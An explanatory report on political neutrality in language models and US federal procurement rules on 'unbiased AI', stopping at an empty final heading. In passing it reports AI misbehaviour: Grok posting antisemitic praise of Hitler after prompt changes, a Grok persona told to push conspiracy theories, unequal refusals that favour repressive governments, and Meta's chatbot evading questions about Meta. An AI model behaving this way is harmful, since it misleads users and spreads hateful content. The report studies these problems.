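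Mazeika and colleagues suggest letting a citizens' assembly decide what a model should value. To test this, they had a large model play six citizens for each question, with profiles drawn from US census data and an even chance of being a Democrat or a Republican. They then trained a small Llama model to match the votes. Its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its views on policy moved visibly away from the left-leaning cluster that contained most models. But no real citizens took part, and the model playing them may itself have been slanted. Even a real assembly could vote to value some lives above others, so most people would want limits on what it may decide.

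### When all three demands can be met

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for a page on race and policing in the United States. The number of people the police kill each year is a matter of fact, and so is the rate for each racial group, but that rate can be calculated per resident or per arrest. The two rates can give quite different impressions, and people on the left and right tend to prefer different ones. An answer that gives only one could be accurate and still be slanted. Giving both and explaining what each can and can't show makes the answer more truthful as well as more neutral.

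The page can then set out what reformers and their opponents want, without recommending either. To be fair to groups, it should describe Black residents and police officers with the same care, without stereotyping either. The chatbot should also give the same page to a teacher who writes in African American English. It can do all of this without giving up accuracy or taking a side.

This works because the page can include more than one figure and more than one point of view, and because most people accept the kind of fairness it needs. The demands conflict when the model has to choose a single word or action. If a user asks whether a transgender woman is a woman, the model can explain how people define the term and what the law says. But if the user asks for a news story about a transgender woman, the model has to choose a pronoun, and either "she" or "he" would follow one side's view. Avoiding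 pronouns throughout would be awkward, and readers on both sides would probably notice and object. More facts won't settle the matter, because the two sides can agree on all of them. The developer has to pick a rule, and can at least publish it so that users know whose view it follows.

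## How can developers make a model more neutral, and at what cost?

Developers can make a model more neutral by changing when it answers, what instructions it gets, how it lays out its answers or how they train it. Each method has drawbacks, and with the cheapest ones the problem tends to reappear elsewhere. The most promising results come from an experiment that retrained a small model by rewarding it for treating left-wing and right-wing subjects alike. Developers can also rebalance the pretraining corpus, but this is expensive and its effect is uncertain.

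| Method | What it changes | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Whether the model answers | Help for the user |
| Neutral system prompt | The instructions behind every conversation | Directness, and predictable behaviour on other topics |
| Fixed two-sided format | The layout of the answer | Views outside the two sides, and accuracy where the evidence favours one |
| Retraining | The model's general habits | Independence from the graders and examples used in training |
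| Choice of perspective | Which slant each user gets | A source of information that opponents share |

### Refusing less

A model's refusals can be politically slanted. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers at the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked ten models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about places that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about places that restrict it. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, mostly to servers in the United States.

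In the Oversight Board's tests, some models refused to write flyers criticising Xi Jinping or Saudi Arabia's crown prince, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote such flyers about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board used few prompts and couldn't determine the cause, but the refusals mostly benefited governments that already silence their critics.

In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta acknowledges that leading models have leaned left, blames the text available on the internet, and promises a model that can explain both sides of a dispute. Meta has also tried to make its models refuse less. It reported that refusals on debated topics fell from 7% in Llama 3.3 to below 2% in Llama 4, and that Llama 4 refused one side but not the other in less than 1% of cases. It also reported that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 and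 about as often as Grok.

Critics objected to Meta's motive and its method. In Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the change a "blatant ideological play" to please the Trump administration. Jesse Dodge, who led the study of C4's blocklist, said refusals help make a model usable for many people and that he didn't know why Meta would advertise having fewer. The LGBTQ+ organisation GLAAD said Llama 4 had already referred to conversion therapy, a discredited practice meant to change people's sexual orientation. 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right* pointed out that Meta was concerned about a left lean, while a large body of research documents discrimination against minorities.

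Meta may well have had political motives, but unequal refusals are a real fault whoever complains about them. GLAAD's objection is harder to answer, because a model could meet all of Meta's targets and still give false balance on whether conversion therapy works, which is a factual question. Meta also didn't list its test questions. In Anthropic's test seven months later, Llama 4 Maverick refused 9% of requests, so the improvement may depend on which questions people ask.

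A product can also behave differently from the model it runs on. *Relative Bias* (2025) reports that the Meta AI chatbot, which ran on Llama 4, gave evasive answers to sensitive questions about Meta, while the openly available version of Llama 4 did not.

Stray and colleagues found that a fixed two-sided format avoids refusals and lowers approval only slightly. But the format suits only some requests. Someone who wants help with a campaign speech doesn't want a paragraph supporting the opponent, and a model that applies the format to every dispute will give conversion therapy the same two-sided treatment as school vouchers.

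### Grok's system prompt

Rewriting a system prompt can be risky, as xAI found in July 2025. Elon Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes how xAI changed Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Such claims still had to be substantiated (Fortune, 2025).

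On July 8, Grok wrote on X that people with Jewish surnames repeatedly appeared in "anti-white" activism. It recommended Adolf Hitler as the person to deal with the problem and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took Grok offline that evening.

xAI's apology, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, blamed a separate change. Late on July 7, an update had accidentally brought back some old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI's engineers ran experiments to find the lines responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. The others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had made Grok amplify whatever extremism was already in the thread.

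If xAI is right, much of the damage came from instructions with no political content. The fault depended on the posts Grok was replying to, so testers who asked Grok political questions one at a time could easily have missed it. However, xAI had an interest in blaming an accident, and experts who spoke to Czopek thought Grok's training material, which included posts on X, had probably contributed too.

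Publishing the prompt didn't make xAI fully accountable. In May, after the "white genocide" episode, the company had promised to publish it. But the software developer Simon Willison noticed that the line about offending politically correct people was missing from xAI's published prompt history.

*The New York Times* measured the political effect of the changes by testing successive versions of Grok's prompt on 41 questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. By July 11, the changes had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right, mainly on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the newspaper's account in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

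xAI's changes to Grok were also unstable. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that xAI's first update after the Hitler posts moved Grok's answers sharply left, and that xAI reversed this within days. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that xAI again allowed "politically incorrect" answers on July 15. A version for businesses, which ran without these instructions, answered the same questions much more neutrally.

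The episode is better evidence of the dangers of untested prompts than of how well neutral prompts work. xAI was trying to correct what Musk saw as the media's bias, and instructions to treat both sides equally may work better.

### Rewarding equal treatment

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, tested both a neutral prompt and retraining. They looked for slant that is hard to see in a single answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long, severe critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam, offering instead to criticise particular doctrines and practices. Either answer might seem reasonable alone, but the bias is visible when they are compared.

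The researchers tested each model on 50 pairs of subjects, one associated with the left and one with the right, such as socialism and capitalism, Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked the model to explain how each subject was good, bad, right or wrong, using five phrasings of each request. This gave 50 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 pairs of answers, which an LLM grader scored in two ways.

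For "sentiment consistency", the grader reads both answers together and checks for differences in rhetoric using a list of 38 techniques, such as writing that one side "noted" something while the other "claimed" it. For "helpfulness consistency", the grader reads each answer separately and judges whether it does what the user asked and supports its points with specific evidence.

A high score for either sentiment or helpfulness can come from undesirable behaviour. A model that hedges on every subject treats the sides alike but helps neither. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, came close to this, with the highest sentiment score of any existing model in the study (48.6%) and the lowest helpfulness score (24.4%). A model that eagerly agrees to every request scores well on helpfulness but can still favour one side through loaded words and selective evidence.

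The "helpfulness consistency" score is an average, so its name is a little misleading. A model that fully helped the left and never helped the right would score 50%, the same as one that half-helped everyone.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B, a model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters, on 500 prompts of each of two kinds. An LLM grader scored the model's answers, and the reward for each one was:

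r = H, if the prompt asked how good or bad something is

r = B × S, if the prompt was "Tell me about" a topic

H runs from −4 for gibberish to 2 for the best answers, with −2 for a refusal. An answer scores 2 only if it takes the position requested, supports it with evidence and shows awareness of strong counterarguments. This scoring discourages both evasion and uncritical agreement.

B rewards balance. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written two reference answers, one as a secret left-wing activist and one as a secret right-wing activist. The grader judged where the new answer fell between them. B is 4 for an answer in the middle, 2 for one that leans somewhat to either side and 1 for one that leans strongly. S rewards substance, with 3 for an answer that reaches a real conclusion, 1 for one that avoids taking a position and 0 for one that gives facts without evaluating them.

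Because the reward multiplies B and S, an empty answer earns nothing, however balanced it is. A perfectly balanced answer earns 4 × 3 = 12 if it reaches a real conclusion and 4 × 1 = 4 if it avoids one. An answer that leans somewhat to one side but reaches a conclusion earns 2 × 3 = 6, so training rewards it more than a perfectly balanced answer that avoids a conclusion. People who think a neutral chatbot should not give verdicts on contested topics will object to this choice. OpenAI's test, for example, counts it as a fault when a model presents political opinions as its own.

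The table shows the results and scores on Anthropic's test of requests from opposite sides. A dash means the study gives no score.

| Model | Sentiment | Helpfulness | Even-handedness (Anthropic's test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
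| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

After training, the small model beat every larger one on all three measures. It was still not fully symmetric, since a model with slight bias in every pair would score 50% for sentiment.

The neutral prompt had a smaller effect. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses in its own app, the sentiment score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. Part of that fall comes from how the study defines helpfulness. Anthropic instructs Claude to end a one-sided piece with opposing views, and the grader marks down answers that discuss such views at length. A debater who asked for one side's case would probably agree with that penalty, but a voter trying to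 decide might not.

### How far to trust the result

Phan and colleagues built both the test and the training method, and the two have a lot in common. The graders in both use the same list of rhetorical techniques, and both include "Tell me how good X is". The result on Anthropic's test is therefore valuable, because other people wrote that test's requests, which look quite different.

LLM graders assigned all these scores. The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro for training and GPT-5.5 for the main test, then repeated the test with three other graders. The retrained model came first every time, but its sentiment score ranged from 45.2% to 61.5% depending on the grader. The order of the other models changed, although Phan and colleagues say that the ranking stayed the same. Among the six larger models in this check, GPT-5.5 had the best average when it graded itself but came fourth under each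 of the other graders.

The meaning of "balanced" also depends on the reference answers. If the left-wing activist is bolder than the right-wing one, the midpoint moves left and the model learns to treat that new midpoint as neutral. The researchers checked for this before choosing Gemini. GPT-5.5 would have been a poor choice because its left and right answers were hard to tell apart for 55.4% of topics. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explores a way to train without a target for balance. Its training answers carry labels from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, in the hope that the model will later give more even-handed answers when the label is "UNBIASED".

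Some of the 50 pairs are disputable too. One matches *The Guardian* with the *Daily Mail*. If one makes more factual errors than the other, an accurate answer will criticise it more, and the grader may count that as bias. The grader's list of faults includes false balance, but this helps only if the grader detects it. Another pair matches Hasan Piker, a socialist streamer, with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist, and many people would say the two don't deserve equal treatment.

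### Does political symmetry help equal treatment?

The researchers also repeated the forced choices between lives that Mazeika and colleagues had designed. Before the training, Qwen3-14B valued the lives of every non-white racial group well below those of white people. The exchange rates between racial groups differed from equality by an average factor of about 38 before the training and about 3.3 afterwards. The factor fell from about 28 to 5 for political groups and from 2.6 to 1.9 for religions.

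The training rewarded political balance and didn't cover how many lives to trade for others, so this result suggests that political symmetry and equal treatment of groups can improve together. It doesn't prove this, because a ratio also shrinks if the model gives more weight to the number of lives. The result also comes from one small model, and it doesn't show whether the training reduced other kinds of unequal treatment, such as prejudice against a dialect.

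The model's policy preferences changed less. On a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5, the model moved from −8.1 to −5.0, still on the Democratic side. A model can apparently learn to treat the two sides more equally without becoming centrist.

### Letting users choose

If people can't agree on what is neutral, a company could offer conservative, liberal and neutral chatbots and let people pick. Building them would not be very hard. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* adapted the same small model separately to political articles from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. The Wikipedia version was more receptive to left-leaning users, and the Grokipedia version to right-leaning ones.

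Letting users choose a model's political perspective may not serve them all equally, because models adopt some perspectives better than others. Debevc and colleagues found that their models had particular trouble answering as someone on the authoritarian left, so users who chose a perspective like that would get answers that represent it less well.

A chosen perspective can also come with false claims. Grok offers several personas, and 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that one was instructed to convince users of conspiracy theories, such as that a secret global cabal controls the world. A company that offers perspectives could avoid this by letting users change which arguments and values the chatbot emphasises, but not its factual claims.

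Developers should also let users choose a perspective themselves, rather than have the model infer one from their nationality. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of how models treat international conflicts, found that two Qwen3.5 models shifted towards the aggressor when the user claimed to come from that country. People who mention their nationality aren't necessarily asking for their government's view.

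Balanced answers lose little approval, so demand for slanted chatbots may be modest. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research in which people preferred the more neutral answers.

### Beyond American politics

*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) reports that training models towards the left or right with English examples shifted the opinions they expressed almost equally in the other Western languages tested. Steering, which adjusts a model's internal activations as it generates text, has less uniform effects. In *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), it reduced the political lean of two small models across many languages, but it worked better on a DeepSeek model than on a Mistral model, whose results varied more by language.

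A correction that carries over to Swedish or Italian is still based on an American idea of the centre, so it may not be right for Sweden or Italy. Phan and colleagues removed training topics about regional conflicts that didn't fit the American left-right divide. They expect the method to work elsewhere with local topics, but they tested it only on American and broadly Western ones.

The reward for balance is harder to use in countries with many parties, because it depends on a midpoint between two reference answers. A parliament with eight parties has 28 possible pairs, each with its own midpoint. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which examines chatbots as writing aids in Sweden's 2026 election, warns that a single ideological score is hard to interpret. The approval-based definition of neutrality doesn't need a midpoint, and Stray and colleagues say it can apply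 to any political system, though they too tested it only in the United States.

Matched questions are also harder to write for international disputes. In the *Poli-Bias* tests, models sometimes rejected one version of a hypothetical conflict as implausible but accepted the version with the countries' roles reversed. This made their answers uneven even if they did not favor either country. Telling the models to accept the premise reduced the problem in three models.

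Developers may need to recheck LLM graders in each new setting. On 50 pairs of answers about conflicts, agreement between two human annotators was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. Claude's agreement with them was 0.50, and that of the Chinese model GLM-4.7 was 0.33. Training a model on either grader's scores would teach it a standard of fairness that these two people often didn't share.

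## What do US federal procurement rules require?

US agencies may buy only language models developed in line with two Unbiased AI Principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The rules bind the agencies and apply to companies only through contracts, so a developer that sells nothing to the government does not have to follow them.

Vendors must promise more to some agencies than to others. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, has dropped the ban on partisan judgements from its standard clause. The Energy Department's clause forbids a model from systematically favouring any viewpoint by default.

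### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on July 23, 2025. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) directs agency heads to "procure only those LLMs developed in accordance with" the two principles.

Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and admit uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

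Ideological neutrality requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas ..." (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

The exception allows a speechwriter at an agency to ask for a one-sided case for tariffs and get one. Under the order, the White House must also let vendors be transparent about ideological judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results. A company could therefore argue that it may put a political instruction in its system prompt if users can easily read it. An agency could reply that the model still has to be a nonpartisan tool.

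The word "intentionally" matters just as much. Audits of training data suggest that filtering web pages for quality can produce a model that leans left, but a developer who does this has not encoded a political judgement on purpose. The order therefore mostly requires what the philosophers call neutrality of intention. The phrase "neutral, nonpartisan tools" could support a stricter reading, but the same sentence also prohibits manipulation, which usually implies a purpose.

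The order's definitions section doesn't define DEI. The introduction describes it as including the distortion of facts about race or sex, the manipulation of how a model's outputs represent race or sex, and discrimination on either basis. Few people would defend these practices as described, but the description also includes "concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism", which many people regard as legitimate ideas or research findings. The order doesn't explicitly allow a model to explain what researchers have found about unconscious bias, but this is probably still allowed, because the order prohibits manipulating answers in favour of a dogma, not discussing one.

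The order's examples of ideological bias include a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. This closely resembles the Gemini episode. But the order defines an LLM as a model that generates "natural-language responses", so its binding rules don't clearly cover image generators.

The order mentions varied training data only once, in the same definition, which describes LLMs as "trained on vast, diverse datasets". It does not require developers to use such data or to check whose writing it contains. Of the three demands, the order covers only accuracy and neutrality.

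Agencies must put the principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. The order states that it creates no legal rights against the government, so a citizen who thinks an agency's chatbot is partisan can't sue under it.

### What vendors have to disclose

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, 120 days to write detailed guidance. OMB issued it three weeks late, on December 11, 2025, as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum restates both principles almost word for word but drops "such as DEI" from the second.

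The order still applies unchanged, but the omission affects the wording that agencies copy. The Energy Department's letter to its contracting officers, for example, repeats the version without DEI.

Vought sets no test of neutrality and no passing score. Agencies must instead obtain enough information from each vendor to decide whether a model complies. At a minimum, they must request:

- the acceptable use policy, which describes permitted and prohibited uses
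- a summary of the model, the system or the data, usually called a card, which often covers the training process, known risks and test scores
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox

Large developers already publish much of this. None of it obliges a vendor to test for political slant, although some cards include such results.

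An agency can demand more information when it thinks the planned use calls for it. It can ask what the developer did in pretraining and post-training that affects factual accuracy, what instructions the system prompt contains for handling contested information, and what the safety filters block. It can also ask about training done outside the United States and changes made to comply with foreign or state rules.

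The longer list also includes the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought's example is a test with pairs of prompts on political topics, the approach Anthropic uses for Claude. The methods matter at least as much as the results, because a score can change greatly with the instructions and questions, as GPT-5.5's did in the reruns of the *Washington Post* test.

Vought notes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for some uses, such as a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. A chatbot that answers the public may need extra documentation.

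*In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the guidance as relatively limited because it bans no particular model and requires only information. That is a fair description of the paperwork, but the order doesn't allow an agency to buy a model if the information shows that the model violates the principles.

Agencies often buy models through resellers, who may know little about how the developer trained the models. Vought accepts that resellers will have less to disclose, but an agency can ask them about anything they added, such as a system prompt, a filter or further training. He also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, the numbers set during training.

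The guidance has several exceptions:

- **National security systems.** Agencies don't have to apply the guidance to them, though Vought encourages it where practicable. A separate presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, sets AI policy for these systems, according to Mondaq.
- **Free open-source models.** The contract requirements don't apply, but agencies should still check such a model against the principles before using it. If an agency paid a company to host the same model, the requirements would presumably apply.
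- **Incidental use by contractors.** A consultant who chooses to use a chatbot for routine administration doesn't trigger the rules.
- **Image and voice generators.** Agencies use the guidance to decide what documents to request "where practicable".

An agency that builds its own model has to document its training and testing in a similar way.

The contract requirements apply to every solicitation or order for an LLM issued after December 11, 2025. Agencies should also add them to existing contracts where practicable, before they use any option to extend those contracts. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies and give employees a way to report biased answers. The memorandum lapses on December 11, 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The executive order has no end date, so agencies would still have to buy compliant models after that, but without the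 memorandum's guidance on how to identify them.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA published its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, on March 6, 2026. The draft covered all AI systems, not only language models. It required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow both principles. It repeated the order's ban on encoding ideological judgements but left out the exception for judgements that users prompt or can see. Read literally, it would have prohibited even a political instruction that the vendor had fully disclosed.

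After criticism from industry, GSA published a revised draft in the Federal Register on June 17. The notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), invited comments until August 3.

The revised June draft was narrower in most respects, but not in its neutrality rules, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) of the law firm Jenner & Block explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Contractors now had to "ensure" compliance, not just try to comply. The draft no longer named DEI, but it kept the ban on favouring "ideological dogmas" and listed ways a contractor might break it. The list, quoted in *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) by the law firm Venable, includes "training data selection", fine-tuning, system prompts and the documents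 a model retrieves while answering.

Neither the March draft nor the order mentions the choice of training data as a way to introduce bias. The June wording would clearly have covered a developer that left out conservative newspapers to tilt a model. It was less clear whether it covered a developer that licensed conservative magazines to offset a left lean, since that is also a political reason for choosing data. A developer whose quality filter unintentionally removed more text from one side could have argued that the word "intentionally", which GSA kept, excluded its case.

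GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, then changed its approach. It added the clause to *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, a memorandum by its senior procurement executive (Koses, 2026). A class deviation lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulations for a category of contracts without first completing a formal rulemaking. GSA updated the memorandum on September 28 and allowed contracting officers to use the clause immediately. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19.

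*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, by the FedScoop reporter Will (2026), quotes the main changes. The table shows what happened to the disputed provisions.

| Provision | March draft | June draft | Final clause, October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEI | Named as an ideological dogma | Not named | Not named |
| "Ideological dogmas" | Model must not favour them | Model must not favour them | No such ban |
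| Training data selection | Not mentioned | Listed as a way to embed ideological judgements | Gone, along with the ban on embedding such judgements |
| Standard of effort | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | "Ensure" that the model follows both | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model factual and objective |
| Government testing | Allowed at any time, including for "unsolicited ideological content" | Still allowed at any time | Still allowed, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
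| Costs of ending the contract | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The final clause keeps most of the truth-seeking principle. Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to "design, train, and configure" a model so that it prioritizes accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty. The clause seems to contain no equivalent duty to be politically neutral.

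GSA's AI acquisitions clause still addresses neutrality indirectly. In *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Will (2026) notes that contractors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although GSA deleted the list of principles. Contractors also have seven days to tell the government about a material change that materially increases bias in a model's outputs or makes them less truthful.

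The government can also run its own automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found unclear. "Unsolicited" suggests that a model may still write partisan text when a user asks for it, as the order allows. Context that the user did not request is harder to classify. If an employee requests a summary of home ownership by race and the model mentions past discrimination in lending, one tester could count that as useful background and another as ideology.

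The clause also appears weaker than the order, which tells agencies to include terms requiring a model to comply with both principles. The clause requires only reasonable efforts towards accuracy, so an agency that buys through a GSA contract may need to add its own neutrality terms.

The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). This includes chatbots, AI agents and AI-enabled document tools, but generally not a contractor's internal use of AI.

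The June draft set out separate duties for four kinds of company in what Holland & Knight (2026) called the LLM supply chain, from developer to service provider. In the final version, a subcontractor's duties depend on whether it handles government data. This could matter for neutrality because the company that trained a model may not be the one that signs the contract.

Existing contracts don't change automatically, but contracting officers can add the clause to them. GSA also planned to include it in the November 6 update of its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts that agencies across the government can order from. A formal rulemaking with another round of public comment is due to follow, but GSA had not announced any dates for it when it released the clause.

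### Energy, the Pentagon and other departments

The Department of Energy has kept a much stronger duty of neutrality. Its May 8, 2026 letter, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, includes a clause for contracts in which AI is a predominant part of the purchase. Under the clause, a model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, but users can still ask for a particular perspective.

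Energy's clause goes beyond the order because it doesn't depend on the developer's intent. If a model consistently writes better arguments for one party because of the text it learned from, the developer may comply with the order's ban on intentional judgements and still breach the clause. The clause is closer to Patten's neutrality of treatment, which compares the help each side gets, than to neutrality of intention.

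The word "viewpoint" is also very broad. It covers the belief that vaccines cause autism, which a truthful model will disfavour. The clause's truth-seeking duty presumably settles such cases, but the clause has no explicit rule for them.

The Department of Energy requires testing as well as documents. Contractors must run and update evaluations designed to detect "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", using paired prompts and ambiguous questions where feasible. They must also check every year that the model still complies. Although the clause resulted from an order against DEI, the word "demographic" means that vendors must look for worse treatment of groups of people as well as political slant.

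Before a purchase, the office that wants the system must also assess its effects on civil rights and privacy and decide what bias testing it needs. High-impact systems, such as those that help decide who gets essential services, need written agreement from the department's chief AI officer.

Contractors must pass the clause on to subcontractors at every level. They must also give advance notice of material changes to training data, if they know of the changes and can disclose them. The letter excludes management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of the national laboratories. The department says the policy is complicated to apply to research and has promised further guidance.

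The Pentagon gives its buyers more discretion. In a memorandum of October 20, 2026, John Tenaglia, who directs its contracting policy, reminded them that compliance with the order and OMB's guidance is mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the three templates that came with the memorandum. One helps an office choose how much transparency to demand, another lists the documents vendors are to submit, and the third provides wording for the contract. The armed services and other parts of the department can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase, so two offices could set different terms for the same model.

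The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, had already taken a position on neutrality in its January 9 AI strategy. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth ruled out models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with objective answers, as R Street Institute's *Tech leader* reports. The strategy is relevant because OMB's guidance exempts national security systems, which include many military systems.

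Other departments have written their own rules. In February, the Department of the Interior's *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) set out procedures for AI contracts, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development created five contract clauses. A company that sells one chatbot across the government may therefore have to meet several standards, and passing one department's review doesn't guarantee passing another's.

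### How a vendor can lose a contract

The order gives the vendor a reasonable period to fix a breach, so a biased answer doesn't automatically end a contract. If the agency terminates the contract for noncompliance after that period, the vendor has to pay the cost of taking the system out of service. To support such terminations, Vought tells agencies to describe the relevant disclosure requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". He intends termination for vendors that refuse to correct an identified problem, not for those whose model made a single mistake.

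GSA's final clause caps what a vendor owes for removal costs at 25% of the order's value. If an agency cancels a $2 million order for cause and spends $700,000 to remove the chatbot, the vendor owes at most $500,000 and the agency has to cover the rest. Under the March draft, a vendor that had failed to follow the principles could have owed the full $700,000, if the amount was reasonable.

In another respect, the final clause is harsher, because it lets the government suspend use of a model at any time. Both earlier drafts tied suspension to performance problems and allowed it only until the contractor had dealt with them.

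The Department of Energy's clause has more steps. The department sends a written notice, and the contractor must then submit a plan and correct the problem at its own expense. If that fails, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, switch off particular functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history, or terminate the contract. A poor record could hurt a company in later bids even if it keeps the contract.

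In its March draft, GSA reserved the right to keep its test questions and methods secret. Pullin and colleagues report that the June version required the government to reveal them only when it cited biased AI as the reason for action against a contractor. The contractor could then have challenged the questions and methods, but would not have seen them in time to prepare for the test.

The government's best-known break with an AI company in early 2026 had a different cause, Anthropic's objection to the Pentagon's demand that it allow Claude to be used for "all lawful purposes" (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*). The administration then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered all agencies to stop using its technology. GSA removed the company from its contract programmes (Venable, *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government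 Use of AI*, 2026).

GSA's March draft included a similar demand, a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose", but the agency dropped it in June. The Anthropic dispute was about how the government could use a model, not whether the model's answers favoured a party, so vendors can learn little from it about how much political slant would lose them a contract.

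## What trade-offs do neutrality rules for government purchases create?

Neutrality rules can keep agencies from buying partisan tools, but they also create a vague standard that officials can use against companies they dislike. The rules may lead vendors to test their models more carefully, or to disclose less about how they built them. GSA's October 2026 clause removed much of the vagueness from its own contracts, though the executive order still binds agencies. Most of the harms that companies and civil liberties groups describe are predictions, because the clause has been mandatory only since October 19.

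### The case for the rules

Suppose a farmer asks an Agriculture Department chatbot how a new tariff will affect soybean prices. A farmer who distrusts the answer can't switch to another Agriculture Department the way they could switch newspapers. Taxpayers of both parties pay for the chatbot, and the law already restricts what federal employees can do for a political party at work. It would be odd to hold software that answers questions in their place to a lower standard.

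Slant is harder to notice when an agency uses a model internally. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) reports that agencies listed 2,133 uses of AI at the start of 2025, not counting the military and intelligence services. The Food and Drug Administration reportedly uses a language model to help review plans for clinical trials. If a model summarised public comments on a proposed rule and left out one side's best arguments, an official might never find out.

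The government is also a customer, and customers normally choose what they buy. A company that dislikes the terms can sell its model to someone else.

Some critics of the rules support their aim. Hickok supports the government's goal of nonpartisan AI and mainly criticizes how it enforces the standard. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), told Will that "we very much do want to evaluate them for bias", but she worries about what officials will count as ideological.

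Conservatives don't all support mandates either. An essay published before the executive order in City Journal, the magazine of the conservative Manhattan Institute, warns that a uniform slant could narrow public debate and tempt conservatives to build slanted models of their own. But it calls mandated neutrality "inherently fraught" because people with different values can't agree on what neutrality is, and it predicts that at least half the country would distrust the Trump administration's version.

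### Tests that vendors cannot see

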